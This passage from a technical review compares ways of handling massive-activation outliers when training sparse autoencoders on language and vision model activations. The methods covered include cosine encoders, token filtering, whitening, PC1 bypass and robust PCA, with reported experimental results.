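Reconstruction is equally good with the old and new scores, but single features predict labels much better with the new one. Accuracy rose from 0.644 to 0.992 on identifying languages and from 0.515 to 0.813 on programming languages, but only from 0.712 to 0.715 on product categories. The average gain is 15 points, or 9 without the two language tasks.

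Accuracy on sentiment fell from 0.915 to 0.880, and Naihin and Stambler suggest that the norm carries useful information for this task. The drop is weak evidence for an exception, since the version with a shared exponent scored 0.924 on the same task.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. In three experiments with the same nominal settings and 50 million tokens, the standard SAE scored 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731, a spread larger than the headline gain. The cosine encoder scored 7 to 12 points higher than the standard SAE in each experiment.

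No feature's exponent ever exceeded 0.5, which Naihin and Stambler take as evidence that training favors direction. But every exponent started at 0, and the exponents had not clearly settled. At layer 27, the mean exponent per feature rose from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. A run in which the exponents started at $a=1$ and fell would be better evidence.

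### Error by norm quartile

Naihin and Stambler also divided the tokens into four equal groups by norm and scored each group separately. In the three lower groups, the standard and cosine SAEs explained nearly the same fraction of the variance, between 0.73 and 0.78. In the top group, the standard SAE scored −184, meaning its squared error was about 185 times the variance within the group. Its reconstructions there had 9.5 times the norm of the input. The cosine SAEs scored 0.33 and 0.25. An SAE from the SAEBench project, trained separately with a similar recipe, scored −136.

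An SAE's error often depends on the token. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error. A score of −184 for the quarter of tokens with the largest norms is hard to reconcile with 77% of variance explained overall. Naihin and Stambler's explanation is that the variance within this group is small compared with the total. For the numbers to fit, it would have to be less than 0.5% of the total, so the group's activations would have to be almost identical.

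More likely, the overall score leaves out the massive activations. There is a similar mismatch in the 50-million-token experiments, where the same two probing scores appear with a variance explained of about 0.72 in one place and at least 0.97 in another.

If so, the failure probably involves under 1% of tokens. A token with 100 times the usual norm has scores 100 times as large, so thousands of weakly aligned features can pass the fixed threshold that BatchTopK uses after training and together overshoot the target. An SAE trained with very few such tokens would not learn to prevent this. Qwen Scope's SAEs, which were trained without extreme norms, also fail badly on them. With $a=0.26$, a norm 100 times the usual multiplies the cosine by only 3.3.

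### Missing features or noisy coefficients

To find the source of the gain in accuracy, Naihin and Stambler matched features that had similar directions and were active on the same tokens in both dictionaries. They found 8,661 matches, which left 55,789 features in the standard SAE unmatched. These features had 86% of their activity in the top norm group, compared with 57% for the unmatched features of the cosine SAE. The activations on which the unmatched standard features were active had an average norm of 9,689, which is 48 times the average over all tokens. An average that high requires many massive activations, since hardly any other tokens at this layer exceed five times the median norm.

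When both SAEs could use only matched features, the accuracy gap shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0. Naihin and Stambler conclude that about 87% of the gain comes from features that the standard SAE never learns because features that detect the norm occupy its dictionary. But two SAEs that differ only in their random seed also have unmatched features, and the comparison doesn't control for this. A language model could describe an equal share of the features in each SAE, which is hard to explain if most of the standard dictionary only detects norm.

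Their own score-swap experiment is stronger evidence against this conclusion. They kept the trained weights fixed and changed only the formula for the score:

| Trained with | Scored with | Variance explained | Accuracy from one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | Inner product | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Inner product | Cosine | 0.599 | 0.763 |
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.707 | 0.766 |
| Cosine | Inner product | 0.612 | 0.698 |

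Switching the standard SAE to cosine scoring raised its accuracy to that of the SAE trained with cosine scoring, so the standard dictionary must already have contained directions that predict the labels. The switch isn't a practical substitute for training with cosine scoring, because it makes reconstruction much worse.

Competition between features can't explain the whole gain either. Naihin and Stambler also trained TopK SAEs with inner-product scores and encoder weights of length 1. Apart from the biases, these scores rank the features for each token in the same order as cosine scores do, but accuracy was 0.645, compared with 0.802 for cosine scoring. When the SAEs kept the coefficients with the largest absolute values, accuracy was 0.668 with inner-product scoring and 0.827 with cosine scoring.

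The remaining difference is the size of the coefficients. SAEBench's test selects features by comparing their average coefficients on texts with and without a label. With inner-product scores, a few large-norm tokens can dominate those averages and keep the test from selecting a feature that tracks the label. This would explain the swap results even if no features are missing, although nobody has tested it separately.

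By contrast, the weight of large-norm tokens in the training loss has little effect on accuracy here. When Naihin and Stambler divided each token's loss by its norm, the standard SAE's accuracy rose from 0.530 to 0.532. Dividing by the squared norm raised it to 0.536, still far below the cosine SAE's 0.648.

The coefficients also affect experiments that remove features. Naihin and Stambler removed the 500 features that best predicted a concept and measured the change in the model's output. The effect on the target concept was similar for the standard SAE (0.44) and the cosine SAE (0.37), but the side effects were much smaller for the cosine SAE (0.017, compared with 0.30). Whatever the cause, this gives the cosine SAE a large practical advantage for removing many features at once.

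### Other layers and models

The gain extends beyond layer 18. At layers 9 and 27 of Qwen3-8B, cosine SAEs trained on 50 million tokens beat the SAEBench project's standard SAEs trained on 500 million, by 17 and 9 points respectively. In smaller experiments across the Qwen3 family, Naihin and Stambler found average gains of 5 points for the 1.7B model, 12 for the 4B model and 9 for the 8B model. Dictionary size made little difference.

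In Gemma-2-2B the gain was only 3.4 points. Naihin and Stambler attribute this to the model's narrower activations. But its outliers are also much milder than Qwen's, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

The gain disappeared in the deep layers of Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B, which use LayerNorm. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of features whose effect the cosine predicted better than the inner product fell from 100% at layer 8 to 40% at layer 24. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm's mean subtraction preserves some information about the norm. But LayerNorm gives $x$ and $2x$ the same output (apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant), so the exception remains unexplained. The exception is also evidence that normalisation alone is not a sufficient reason to use the cosine.

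The cosine encoder has two other known weaknesses. When Naihin and Stambler multiplied norms by random factors between 0.5 and 2 during training, variance explained fell by 4.5% to 5.8% with the cosine encoder and by 1.8% to 3.4% with the standard encoder. They also could not get JumpReLU or Gated SAEs to the target sparsity, so the comparison doesn't cover them.

### Other encoders that discount the norm

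Some SAEs, such as those of Gao and colleagues, remove the activation's norm before encoding. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which studies models that control robots, does the same after centring and trains the SAE to reconstruct the rescaled activation. In these designs the norm affects neither the score nor the loss, whereas an SAE with the cosine encoder must still reconstruct the original activation. Naihin and Stambler's main comparison does not include an SAE that removes the norm first, so it can't show whether a learned exponent is better than simply rescaling the data.

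An earlier proposal, *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, limits every coefficient to between 0 and 1 and lets dictionary vectors have any length. In tests on GPT-2, this made the sum of the coefficients largely independent of the layer's average norm. But the norms then had to be stored in the dictionary, and some of its vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, perhaps with different lengths. Reconstruction was slightly worse and training took longer. After readers objected that the SAEs in the main comparison had different numbers of active features, the author added a comparison at one layer where the numbers nearly matched, and it showed no visible difference in performance.

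In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that BatchTopK favours features with rare but very large values. Their Sampled-SAE gives each feature one score for the whole batch and lets only the highest-scoring features compete in BatchTopK. On layer 6 of Pythia-160M, limiting the pool to three to five times $k$ features gave better probing accuracy than BatchTopK alone, with somewhat worse reconstruction.

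Oozeer and colleagues' explanation for this gain is doubtful. They write that scoring features by the norm of their values across the batch favours a feature with value 10 on half the tokens over one with value 100 on 5% of them. In a batch of 100 tokens, the sums of squares are 5,000 and 50,000, so the rare feature actually scores higher. Their experiment on synthetic data couldn't settle the question because the Sampled-SAEs reconstructed the data poorly.

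## Filtering, rescaling or separating the outliers

Most remedies for outliers act before encoding. Researchers drop the outlier tokens, rescale the activations, or remove the first principal component (PC1) and handle it separately. A cosine score instead changes how the encoder responds to a token's norm. If the dictionary is already trained, researchers can still correct the ranking of its features.

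### Dropping tokens before training

The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope teams filtered tokens by identity, while the Qwen team filtered them by norm. *Qwen-Scope* attributes the norm filter to Marks and colleagues (2024) and justifies it as a way to stabilise training. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the open-source training library SAELens, lists a rescaling setting but no token filter among the library's core options, and refers readers elsewhere for the full list.

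The rescaling setting in the guide's examples divides all activations by one constant based on their average norm. As in Llama Scope, this leaves the outliers just as extreme relative to ordinary tokens. The outliers also inflate the constant. By a rough estimate, the outliers in Qwen-2.5-7B could raise the average norm fivefold, so ordinary tokens would enter the SAE at a fifth of the intended size.

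To measure what filtering does, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs only on tokens whose distance from the mean was at most ten times the median distance. Each cell gives the standard SAE first and the filtered one second:

| Model | Content FVU, ordinary tokens | Total FVU, all tokens | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.6% / 13.4% | 0.43% / 353% | 4.11 / 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.9% / 22.8% | 0.91% / 8.0% | 3.20 / 3.50 |
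| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.8% / 34.3% | 0.04% / 31.5% | 2.50 / 2.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% / 19.5% | 4.4% / 644% | 3.04 / 3.77 |

Ordinary tokens benefit very little from filtering. In GPT-2, only about 65 of some 2,900 live features help reconstruct PC1, so filtering frees little capacity. The filtered SAEs also reconstruct outlier tokens badly. GPT-2's total FVU is 3.53, meaning that the squared error is three and a half times the variance, and splicing in the reconstruction more than triples perplexity compared with the standard SAE. A researcher can avoid this damage by keeping the original activation for every token that the filter would have removed, but the dictionary then doesn't account for those tokens.

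In Qwen-2.5-7B, filtering gave worse results even on ordinary tokens. This may be partly because the SAE still subtracts a mean that the outliers have shifted, which leaves every remaining token with the same large offset for the features to reconstruct. The standard SAE has to reconstruct this offset too. On ordinary tokens in Qwen, 27 of its 64 active features are partly aligned with PC1, compared with about three in GPT-2 and one in Pythia-1.4B. The offset therefore can't fully explain why filtering does worse than the standard method, but it is a good reason to recompute the centre after filtering.

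Dropping first tokens from training also only partly stabilizes importance rankings. In GPT-2, where nearly all outliers are first tokens, it raised the proportion of the top 50 features that were shared from 5.5% to 40%. The ranking still counted damage at the first position, where the SAE had not been trained.

### Special tokens in chat models

Filtering out tokens by identity loses more information in chat models, because their special tokens mark who is speaking and where a turn begins. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Llama and Qwen chat models on complete dialogues in the chat format. They processed each dialogue separately, whereas the usual practice is to join unrelated documents and cut them into blocks of 2,048 tokens.

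On special tokens alone, a ReLU SAE trained on blocks of general text at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had about 23 times the squared error of one trained on whole dialogues. An SAE trained on blocks made from the dialogue data had 1.8 times the error of the whole-dialogue SAE. Most of the improvement in this case therefore comes from the choice of training data, and keeping the dialogues separate adds a smaller gain.

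Li and colleagues also strengthened features that are highly active on special tokens while the model answered 1,010 instructions. Moderate strengthening improved the answers, while large increases made them repetitive. Li and colleagues suggest that these features encode essential reasoning capabilities, but the experiment does not establish this, since strengthening a feature can change an answer without the feature encoding the reasoning behind it. The special tokens still clearly matter to the output, so a dictionary that omits them is a poor basis for studying how a chat model follows instructions.

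### Giving every token the same norm

Unit-norm rescaling keeps all the tokens but removes the extra weight of those far from the mean. It divides each centred activation by its norm, trains the SAE on the result and multiplies the reconstruction by the stored norm. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs use coordinate normalisation, which also subtracts each activation's average across its dimensions.

When Delisle and Tan tested both on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, content FVU changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. The loss with the reconstruction rose slightly in GPT-2, from 4.114 to 4.129. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, coordinate normalisation raised content FVU from 32% to 47% and the loss from 2.50 to 2.66.

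The shifted mean may explain the Qwen result. If an ordinary token lies 280 units from the mean along PC1 and 65 units in the other directions, dividing by its norm gives 0.97 along PC1 and 0.23 elsewhere. About 95% of its squared length is then an offset that it shares with all other ordinary tokens. Rescaling gives each token equal weight in the loss, but nearly all of that weight falls on the offset. Subtracting a centre that is robust to outliers, such as the geometric median, should help, but Delisle and Tan did not test this.

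### Whitening the directions

Whitening rescales directions instead of tokens. Let the columns of $V$ be the principal components and $\lambda_i$ their variances. The whitened activation is

$$y=\operatorname{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_i+\varepsilon}}\right)V^\top(x-\bar{x}),$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the formula from magnifying directions with almost no variance. With $\varepsilon=0$, every component has variance 1.

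Whitening also limits the size of massive activations. If a fraction $p$ of tokens are outliers along PC1, their whitened coordinate along PC1 is about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, regardless of how far out they were before whitening. In GPT-2, where 1.4% of tokens are outliers, this coordinate is about 8.4, while an ordinary token has a whitened norm of about 28 across all 768 dimensions.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Gemma-2-2B. They trained SAEs of two sizes at several sparsity levels and scored them with SAEBench. These are averages over all settings, with higher scores better:

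| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preserved prediction loss | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Accuracy from one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The last two measures test whether removing a few features erases one concept, such as gender, without disturbing others. Whitening improved single-feature accuracy by about five points for both kinds of SAE. For TopK, the changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant.

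Whitening raises the ReLU SAE's score on targeted probe perturbation by 372%, a gain that Sarawatula and Klindt highlight, but the score starts close to zero. On both removal measures, a ReLU SAE with whitening still scores below a TopK SAE without it. Sarawatula and Klindt call the losses in reconstruction modest. The preserved-loss score of the TopK SAEs falls by only 2%, but its distance from a perfect score triples, from 0.010 to 0.032.

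Their explanation is that whitening makes sparser solutions better at recovering the true features. In a two-dimensional simulation, they mixed two sparse sources and scored every pair of candidate directions on a fine grid. The sparsest pairs were the closest to the true directions only after whitening. The simulation has as many sources as dimensions, so it leaves out superposition, the case researchers use SAEs for.

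Whitening changes the encoder's input, the starting point of training and the space in which the sparsity rule applies. Sarawatula and Klindt undo it before they compute the reconstruction error, so high-variance directions count as much as before, and the gains don't come from giving PC1 less weight in the loss. PC1's share of the variance probably wasn't extreme in their data either, since an SAE that reconstructs PC1 explains at least that share, and theirs explained about 80% of the variance on average.

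Delisle and Tan tested whitening on extreme outliers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where whitening improved the model's loss, it lowered content error by 39% but raised total error to 2.4 times the standard value. About three quarters of that total error lies along PC1, by a calculation from their figures.

In Qwen, their version of whitening mainly shrinks PC1 relative to the other components. They set $\varepsilon$ to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance, which is about 300 times the average variance of the other components. The formula therefore multiplies almost all the other components by nearly the same number, which mostly preserves their relative sizes. PC1's share of the variance falls from 99.9% to roughly 10%. The method is similar to removing PC1 and gives similar results.

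In models with milder outliers, the same $\varepsilon$ equalises more of the other components, and the benefit disappears. Content FVU changed by less than half a percentage point in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. The evidence that whitening remedies massive activations therefore comes from one model.

### Carrying PC1 around the dictionary

PC1 bypass removes the dominant direction from the SAE's task and returns it afterwards. Let $v_1$ be the unit vector along PC1. The matrix $P=v_1v_1^\top$ keeps only the part of a vector along PC1, and $Q=I-P$ keeps the rest. The SAE encodes only the rest:

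$$z=\text{TopK}\Big(\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(Q(x-\bar{x})-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big)\Big).$$

The reconstruction then adds back the original PC1 part:

$$\hat{x}=\bar{x}+b+Dz+P(x-\bar{x}).$$

For a GPT-2 outlier 3,000 units out, one dot product now represents the 3,000 exactly, so all 64 active features can describe the remainder. The model still receives the large value that its attention sinks may depend on. In the table, the middle sharing column shows results for a correction that doesn't require retraining, described below. The last two columns compare bypass with the standard SAE.

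| Model | Top-50 sharing, standard | PC1-aligned features excluded | PC1 bypass | Change in content FVU | Change in splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% | −2.2% | −8.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 13% | 87% | 83% | −1.4% | −7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% | 90% | 92% | −1.6% | −10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4% | 96% | 95.5% | −1.9% | −10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | −4.9% | −3.2% |
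| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 95% | 99.5% | −33.9% | −43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 96% | 93.5% | −1.2% | −4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 92% | 94.5% | −0.8% | −2.8% |

Bypass makes the important features reproducible in every affected model, raising top-50 sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also works with BatchTopK and JumpReLU, raising sharing in Qwen from about 32% to at least 95%. Removing one direction is enough, since removing PC1 in Pythia-160M raised sharing from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 50 components gave 74–90%.

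Bypass improves reconstruction by a large amount only in Qwen. Outlier tokens are 1.9% of the total there and account for two thirds of the reduction in content error, but the error on ordinary tokens also fell by 15%, compared with 2% in GPT-2. Qwen's ordinary tokens probably benefit because bypass also removes the offset from the shifted mean, so a better centre might achieve part of the same gain.

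Bypass stores one extra number per token, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, so Delisle and Tan repeated it with 63 active features plus the PC1 coefficient. Bypass kept 99% of its improvement in content FVU in Qwen, 80% in Pythia-1.4B, 75% in GPT-2 and 68% in Gemma-2-2B.

The smaller reductions in loss after splicing are less certain because the table's values come from one training seed. In a separate comparison on GPT-2, with three seeds and fewer texts, bypass did not lower the loss. It was 4.114 for both the standard SAE and bypass, and 4.116 for bypass with the matched budget. In Qwen, the matched-budget version did lower the loss, from 2.505 to 2.465.

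### Where bypass does not help

Bypass is unnecessary at layers without a dominant direction. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for 11% of the variance, top-50 sharing went from 96% to 92% with bypass. A PC1 of that size may reflect ordinary content, and removing it would hide that content from the dictionary. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 partly predicts how surprising the next token is. Bypass preserves this information for the model, but the researcher sees it only as a single unexplained number.

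Bypass also improves gradient-based rankings less in some models. When Delisle and Tan multiplied each coefficient by its gradient, bypass raised top-50 sharing in Gemma-2-9B from 16% to only 46.5%.

In the vision model DINOv2-base, bypass lowered content FVU slightly, from 0.343 to 0.333, while removing a random direction did not. But with bypass, the share of all features that recur between runs fell from 29% to 17%. Nobody has explained this drop, but one possible reason is that features close to PC1 match one another easily, so removing PC1 also removes some of those matches. The experiment used few images.

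### Are the new top features easier to describe?

Delisle and Tan had one language model write a description of each of the 100 most important features from text on which it was active. A second model then judged from the description whether the feature would be active on new text. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Each cell gives the standard SAE first and bypass second:

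| Model | Qwen explains, Mistral judges | Mistral explains, Qwen judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 / 0.727 | 0.665 / 0.715 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 / 0.732 | 0.669 / 0.743 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 / 0.722 | 0.586 / 0.699 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 / 0.742 | 0.831 / 0.733 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 / 0.760 | 0.789 / 0.751 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.761 / 0.768 | 0.728 / 0.757 |

Scores rose where the top features had been unstable but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The fall in Llama was well outside the margin of error. It was even larger, from 0.78 to about 0.59, when the judge had to tell a feature's texts from those of a similar feature.

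Llama's tiles are very easy to describe and detect because they are active almost only on the start token. Losing them could therefore lower the average score without making the dictionary less clear. The scores of 100 randomly chosen Llama features hardly changed, which fits this explanation. In GPT-2, the first token is an ordinary word, so the same kind of feature is hard to recognise from a short excerpt.

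The gains also depend on the test. Bypass did not improve results in GPT-2 or Qwen when the test used the harder comparison texts and Mistral wrote the descriptions.

### Dictionaries trained on two sets of activations

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that jointly reconstructs two activations of the same token, such as those from two layers or two stages of training. Researchers use crosscoders to find what two models share and where they differ, so a researcher could mistake unstable features for real differences.

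Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B. Top-50 sharing between seeds was 3% to 4% with the standard method and 83% to 93% when they bypassed the first principal component (PC1) in both inputs. Sharing stayed below 4% when they instead normalised each input separately or bypassed a random direction. Bypassing PC1 also reduced content FVU by 21% to 31%, compared with 1.6% in an ordinary SAE on the same model.

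This experiment ranked features by how much they contribute to the reconstruction, so features that rebuild a dominant PC1 come out on top almost by definition. The fall in content error doesn't depend on the ranking, so it is better evidence that the outliers had been using up capacity.

### Correcting the ranking without retraining

Researchers who cannot retrain a dictionary can exclude every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01 and rank the rest. This removes between 0.7% and 3.9% of live features, and the new top 50 features recur about as often as they do with bypass. The filter doesn't change reconstruction, so the dictionary still uses nearly all its active features on PC1 when it encodes an outlier.

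The fixed cut-off is stricter in narrow models. Cosines between random directions tend to be larger in fewer dimensions, so about 2.4% of random directions would exceed the cut-off in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, but almost none would in the 3,584 of Qwen-2.5-7B. A cut-off that depends on the dimension would discard fewer features by chance.

If the outliers are all first tokens, a researcher can instead ignore the first position when measuring damage. This removed most of the problem in GPT-2, but it should help less in Qwen-2.5-7B, where later tokens also have massive activations.

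Reproducible features aren't necessarily useful, so Delisle and Tan tested whether the corrected rankings help to control a model. They built sentences in which the model must choose between "is" and "are". For each sentence they made a donor, with the subject changed from singular to plural or the reverse, and a control, with only another noun changed. From the top 50 features of each ranking they picked five and copied their values from the donor:

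$$h'=h+\lambda\sum_{j\in J}\big[z_j(h_{\text{donor}})-z_j(h)\big]\,d_j .$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $J$ is the set of five features, and setting $\lambda=1$ copies the donor's values exactly. An edit succeeds if it flips the verb and the same edit with the control sentence as donor does not.

| Model | Standard ranking | PC1-aligned features excluded | PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
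| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

Doubling the change raised success with the corrected ranking to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen, but success with the standard ranking stayed at or near zero. A single feature produced almost all of the effect. In Pythia-1.4B, editing one feature gave 31.8% success and editing five gave 31.9%. The standard SAE already contained this feature, since excluding features from a ranking doesn't alter the dictionary, but tiles had pushed it out of the top 50. The edit also worked after Delisle and Tan replaced each feature with its closest match from another seed.

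The test measures how well each ranking works as a shortlist. A researcher who searched the whole dictionary for features that affect the verb might have found the same feature without any correction. The benefit also varies by task. When the model had to work out which of two people received something, the corrected ranking raised success from 0.4% to 12% in GPT-2, but no ranking exceeded 4% in any other model.

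### A separate dictionary for outlier tokens

Outlier tokens could also have their own dictionary, so that they don't compete with ordinary tokens for features. This makes sense only if the outliers carry content worth describing. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, tried it on layer 8 of DINOv2-small, training one SAE on the 2.37% of image patches with the largest norms and another on the register tokens of a version of the model trained with registers.

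A vision-language model described the image patches on which each feature was most active. Features from high-norm patches mostly corresponded to background and texture, while features from registers mostly corresponded to objects and other high-level concepts. Varma and colleagues conclude that outlier patches act as a "texture sink", which stores structural information away from the rest of the image.

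The descriptions are weak evidence for this. High-norm patches tend to lie in the background, so a description of the patch will mention background and texture regardless of what the token stores. The selection rule also takes the top 2.37% of patches even if no gap in norm separates them from the rest. The outlier SAE's reconstructions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the original activations. If the selected patches had shared one dominant direction, as massive activations do, the SAE could easily have reached a much higher value.

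Varma and colleagues also set the five most active features to zero and measured how much the model's final patch representations changed. The cosine similarity dropped by 48% when the features came from registers and by 0.3% when they came from outlier patches. But zeroing the five least active register features caused a drop of 47%, so the effect hardly depends on what the features represent. Replacing one of the four registers with its average changed almost nothing, but replacing a second as well caused a drop of about 50%. The model evidently depends on its registers, but the experiment doesn't show what they contain.

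In language models, whether outliers justify a separate dictionary depends on the token. The first token's activation can't contain information about the text that follows, but the activation of a later delimiter or chat marker can contain information from all the preceding text, which a separate dictionary could describe. That dictionary would have little training data, because at GPT-2's rate a sample of five million tokens contains only about 70,000 outliers.

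### Matching the remedy to the outlier

The token norms and the mean and spread of each dimension are usually enough to identify the pattern. Comparing the model with one known to train well can also help, as it did when OSU NLP Group diagnosed its birdsong model.

| Pattern | Remedy | Main cost or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Massive activations on start tokens only | Leave these tokens out of training, scoring and replacement | The dictionary cannot describe them, and other tokens may become outliers in text without a start token |
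| Massive activations on later tokens too | PC1 bypass | One number per token stays unexplained |
| Massive activations, with a dictionary already trained | Exclude PC1-aligned features from the ranking | Reconstruction does not improve |
| Constant offset | Centre the activations, or record them after a normalisation layer | Recording elsewhere changes what the dictionary describes |
| Heavy tail of norms | Unit-norm rescaling or cosine scoring | Rescaling requires storing the norm and fails if outliers have shifted the centre |
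| Variance concentrated in a few directions | Whitening | Noise in weak directions gains weight, and total error rises |
| High-norm image patches | Registers | The extreme values move to the registers, which then need their own analysis |

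## Robust principal components and robust dictionary learning

Robust statistics, which grew out of work by Huber and Hampel in the 1960s, includes versions of PCA and dictionary learning that limit how much a few extreme data points can change the result. Most of these methods assume that outliers are scattered or arbitrary, but massive activations all point in nearly the same direction, which is the hardest case for several of these methods.

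### Two measures of robustness

The breakdown point, the fraction of the data one must replace to move an estimate arbitrarily far, is zero for PCA and one half for the median. For any estimate of a centre, if the estimate shifts along with the data, *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) gives a maximum breakdown point of one half, beyond which the outliers are the majority.

The influence function measures the effect of a very small amount of contamination. If $T(F)$ is the estimate for a distribution $F$, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data moves to the point $x$, it is

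$$\text{IF}(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\,\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\delta_x$ puts all its weight on $x$. *A method for sparse and robust independent component analysis* (2025) describes a bounded influence function as one way to define a robust estimate. The covariance doesn't have one, because a token's influence on it grows with the square of its distance from the mean.

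Some papers on SAEs and PCA use "robust" to mean something other than resistant to outliers. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, mean that features should still work on new kinds of text. They replace random tokens with an ellipsis during training, which breaks up words that often occur together, but they keep the squared-error loss. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the robust model is one trained on adversarial inputs, and the SAE is standard. Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, optimise PCA against worst-case changes to its coefficients to make the components sparse. They state that their method is not meant to resist outliers.

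### Spherical PCA needs a robust centre

The earlier example is a convenient test. In it, 1% of tokens lie 50 units out along a direction $u$. The ordinary tokens lie one unit from their mean, with at most 4% of their variance along any direction.

The geometric median $m$ minimises $\sum_i\lVert x_i-m\rVert$, so every token pulls on it with the same strength, however far away it is. If the outliers are a fraction $p$ of the tokens and shift the median by a distance $c$ along $u$, the pulls balance when

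$$(1-p)\,\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}=p .$$

For $p=1\%$, this gives $c\approx0.01$, whereas the mean moves by 0.5. Moving the outliers farther out would not shift the median further, and $c$ becomes infinite only when $p$ reaches one half.

Spherical PCA moves every token onto a sphere around the centre before it looks for the main directions. It uses the eigenvectors of

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{(x_i-m)(x_i-m)^\top}{\lVert x_i-m\rVert^2},$$

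which statisticians call the spatial-sign covariance matrix. *Spatial Sign based Principal Component Analysis for High Dimensional Data* (2024) notes that its influence function depends only on a point's direction from the centre. In the example, the outliers contribute 1% of the total along $u$, whether they lie 50 or 5,000 units out. The largest ordinary component keeps its 4% and comes first.

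This works only with a good centre. *The spatial sign covariance matrix and its application for robust correlation estimation* (2016) calls the geometric median the canonical choice. If the mean is used as the centre, each ordinary token is offset by 0.5 along $u$, which accounts for 20% of its squared distance from the centre. Rescaling doesn't remove this offset, so $u$ gets about 21% of the total and is again the leading component. The same kind of offset probably spoiled the rescaling of Qwen-2.5-7B's activations.

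| Method | Share along $u$ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 96% |
| Spherical PCA centred on the mean | 21% |
| Spherical PCA centred on the geometric median | 1% |
| Covariance without the farthest 0.5% of tokens | 93% |
| Covariance without the farthest 5% of tokens | About 0% |

Even with the right centre, spherical PCA fails once the outliers' share of the tokens exceeds the largest ordinary component's share of the variance, which in the example happens at just under 4%. GPT-2 should be below its threshold, since 1.4% of its tokens are outliers and Delisle and Tan found that its leading component accounts for 3.9% of the variance when the first position is excluded.

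Spherical PCA can also change the ordinary components. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) proves that $S$ has the same eigenvectors as the covariance, in the same order, if the data are elliptically symmetric, as normally distributed data are. Activations built from sparse features generally aren't elliptically symmetric. Rescaling reduces the weight of a concept that appears only on tokens with a large norm, even if those tokens are not massive activations.

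### Trimming and reweighting

A trimmed covariance leaves out the tokens farthest from a robust centre. Its breakdown point is roughly the fraction removed, so the researcher needs an upper bound on the number of outliers. In the example, removing 0.5% of the tokens leaves half of the outliers, which still put 93% of the variance along $u$. Removing 5% eliminates all the outliers, but also the most distant 4% of the ordinary tokens. Where a gap in norm separates the outliers from the ordinary tokens, as in Qwen3-8B-Base, a cut-off inside the gap avoids losing those ordinary tokens.

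Least-trimmed squares PCA leaves out the points that the components reconstruct worst. This is riskier for massive activations because, if the algorithm starts from ordinary PCA, its first component is the outlier direction $u$, which reconstructs the outliers perfectly. The algorithm then removes ordinary tokens, refits the components and finds $u$ again.

M-estimators of covariance have a similar weakness. They give less weight to points farther from the centre, but they measure distance relative to the covariance they are estimating. If enough outliers lie along one line, the estimated covariance can stretch along it until they no longer look distant. *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter* (2014) traces the estimators' low breakdown point to outliers that lie in a low-dimensional plane through the centre. Some M-estimators tolerate outliers in nearly half of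 the data if none are arranged this way, but such arrangements limit the breakdown point to at most about one divided by the number of dimensions. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, that is 0.13%, a tenth of the model's share of outliers.

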